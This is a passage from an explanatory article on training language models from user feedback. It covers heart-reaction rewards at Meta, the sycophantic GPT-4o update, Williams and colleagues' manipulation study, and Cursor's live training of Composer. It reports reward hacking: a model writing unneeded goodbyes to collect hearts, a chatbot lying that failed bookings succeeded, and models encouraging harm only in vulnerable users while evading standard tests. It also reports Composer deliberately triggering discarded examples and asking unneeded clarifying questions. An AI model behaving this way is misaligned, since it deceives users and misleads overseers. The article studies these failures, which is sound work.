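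The results with Athene suggest that authored prompts can be misleading. Without user profiles, the trained 8B model beat GPT-4 Turbo's responses on AlpacaEval 77% of the time. In real users' conversations, it won only 47.9% of comparisons with ChatGPT responses from 2023 and 2024. The two tests used different judges, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

Ten people also judged 50 responses each. They preferred the model trained on complaint-based rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, and the one trained with Athene and user profiles 74.0% of the time. These results confirm that the training worked, but the judges didn't compare either model with its control, so only o3's verdicts suggest that user information made the difference. The judges also weren't the WildChat users whose preferences the models were meant to learn.

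### Learning from the next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, from March 2026, describes a method that needs no rewrites or reward model. The model reads the user's follow-up message and recalculates the probability of each token in the earlier response. Training then adjusts each token according to:

advantage = ln [P(token, given the request and follow-up) / P(token, given the request)]

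Suppose a user asks whether water is wet, wants only a yes or no, and complains when the model continues after "YES". The model gave the first unwanted token a probability of 0.8. If it gives that token a probability of 0.1 with the complaint in its context, the advantage is ln(0.1/0.8), or −2.08, and training makes the token less likely. If the user had changed the subject instead of complaining, the probability would barely have changed and the model would have learned almost nothing.

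The researchers trained small Qwen3 models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, using the original ChatGPT responses and the users' follow-ups. In another run, they trained the 8B model on 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

| Test | Prompts | Qwen3-4B, before and after | Qwen3-8B, before and after | Qwen3-8B, random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mostly authored | 37.9, 46.1 | 49.3, 51.9 | 50.7 |
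| IFEval | Authored | 81.9, 83.2 | 83.9, 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | User | 9.0, 7.8 | 14.0, 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing | User | 8.0, 7.9 | 13.7, 16.2 | 14.0 |

Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard user prompts, a milder version of the reversal that Liu and colleagues found. The loss could be due to chance, since a score of 9% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The 8B model improved on every measure when trained on WildFeedback. When it was trained on random conversations instead, it gained less overall and its score on hard prompts fell slightly.

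Scores on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, rose in every run, so learning from users' reactions doesn't have to make a model worse at following detailed requests. The harm in Liu and colleagues' experiment probably came from imitating whole responses that didn't fit the requests. This method avoids that by adjusting only the tokens that the follow-up affects.

### Training for heart reactions

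These experiments used old logs, so the users never saw the trained models. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested their models on people using Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users could mark a response with a heart, and did so for about one in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts.

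They then trained three copies of Llama 3 70B. Each had a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3. The weight of the heart reward was 0 for one copy, 0.1 for another and 0.3 for the third. Each copy answered at least a million real prompts.

| Weight of heart reward | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
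| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. The loss of helpfulness was measured with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, so users may not have noticed it. But the goodbyes were plainly a fault. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and responses with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The model trained with the strongest reward for hearts learned to write goodbyes when the user wasn't leaving, sometimes in consecutive responses.

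Exploiting a flaw in the reward in this way is called reward hacking. The reward model had performed very well with earlier chatbots, but this didn't reveal the flaw because nobody had trained those chatbots to raise its score. In ordinary conversations, "bye" was a useful sign of a happy user, but it stopped being one once a model was rewarded for writing it.

Reducing the weight to 0.1 stopped the repeated goodbyes but lost about two-thirds of the extra hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score, but they didn't test this. Their attempt to remove training examples in which users had withheld hearts from justified refusals barely reduced the reward model's bias against refusing. They relied on the separate safety reward instead, but safety scores still fell somewhat.

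### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a ChatGPT update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with changes involving ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable responses, so they probably increased sycophancy further.

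OpenAI's early assessment includes no measurements of sycophancy and no results for a version of the update without the thumbs reward, so it is unclear how much the ratings were to blame. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The update also did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users. The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback the model had just learned to attract.

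OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good, and to invite some users to test models early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Doing so would help with advice that feels good at first but later causes trouble. However, long-term satisfaction is harder to measure and to connect to any one response. Han and colleagues warn that it is much harder to predict from a response whether users will keep coming back than whether they will react with a heart.

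### Manipulating the users who reward it

Months before this update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced more extreme behavior with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the responses, and the researchers used KTO to train Llama on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

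In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Simulated users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In other settings, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage drug use or theft when the user wanted encouragement.

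Most real users would not reward such advice, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues made only some users vulnerable to it. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from the conversation and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

An invented example shows why training would favor this. Suppose that 80% of ordinary users approve of honest advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while the percentages are the other way around for vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average approval is:

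| Behavior | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 78.6% |
| Harmful to everyone | 11.4% |
| Harmful only to vulnerable users | 80.0% |

A trial of the third model would show a small improvement over the honest model, but would not reveal what the third model was doing to one user in 50.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the behavior. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. These tests don't contain the cues the model had learned to associate with a vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting responses to the kinds of conversations used in training, which only the developer can do. Test prompts taken from general user traffic would be better than authored ones only if they included enough conversations with vulnerable people.

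One of the two remedies the researchers tried was adding safety data to the training mix. This did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but no version tested worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model began discouraging users from booking at all, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to flag. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones that were not removed.

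The study's main weakness is that language models played the users, following instructions that made some of them easy to exploit. Real vulnerable people may behave differently. The experiments show that training can produce a model that finds and exploits such users if they exist, but they don't measure how many there are. The problem also appeared in larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

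### Live training in a coding tool

By mid-2026, the coding tool Cursor was training its model Composer on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a repeating cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects users' interactions with the current model, converts them into rewards, updates the model and checks it on a set of coding tests. If the results show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version to users.

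In a live comparison involving Composer 1.5, this training increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no confidence intervals or starting rates, so it is hard to tell how many users would notice.

Composer also exploited flaws in its rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example couldn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

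Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This was harder to distinguish from good behavior than a broken tool call, since a question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. The company noticed because the share of responses with edits was falling, and it changed the reward to stop the decline.

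Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users with work to do will complain. That is plausible for code, where a user soon finds out whether a program runs and may delete an edit that doesn't work. The argument is much weaker for personal advice, because someone who enjoys being flattered won't complain. Han and colleagues found the largest increases in hearts in role-play, relationship support and companionship.
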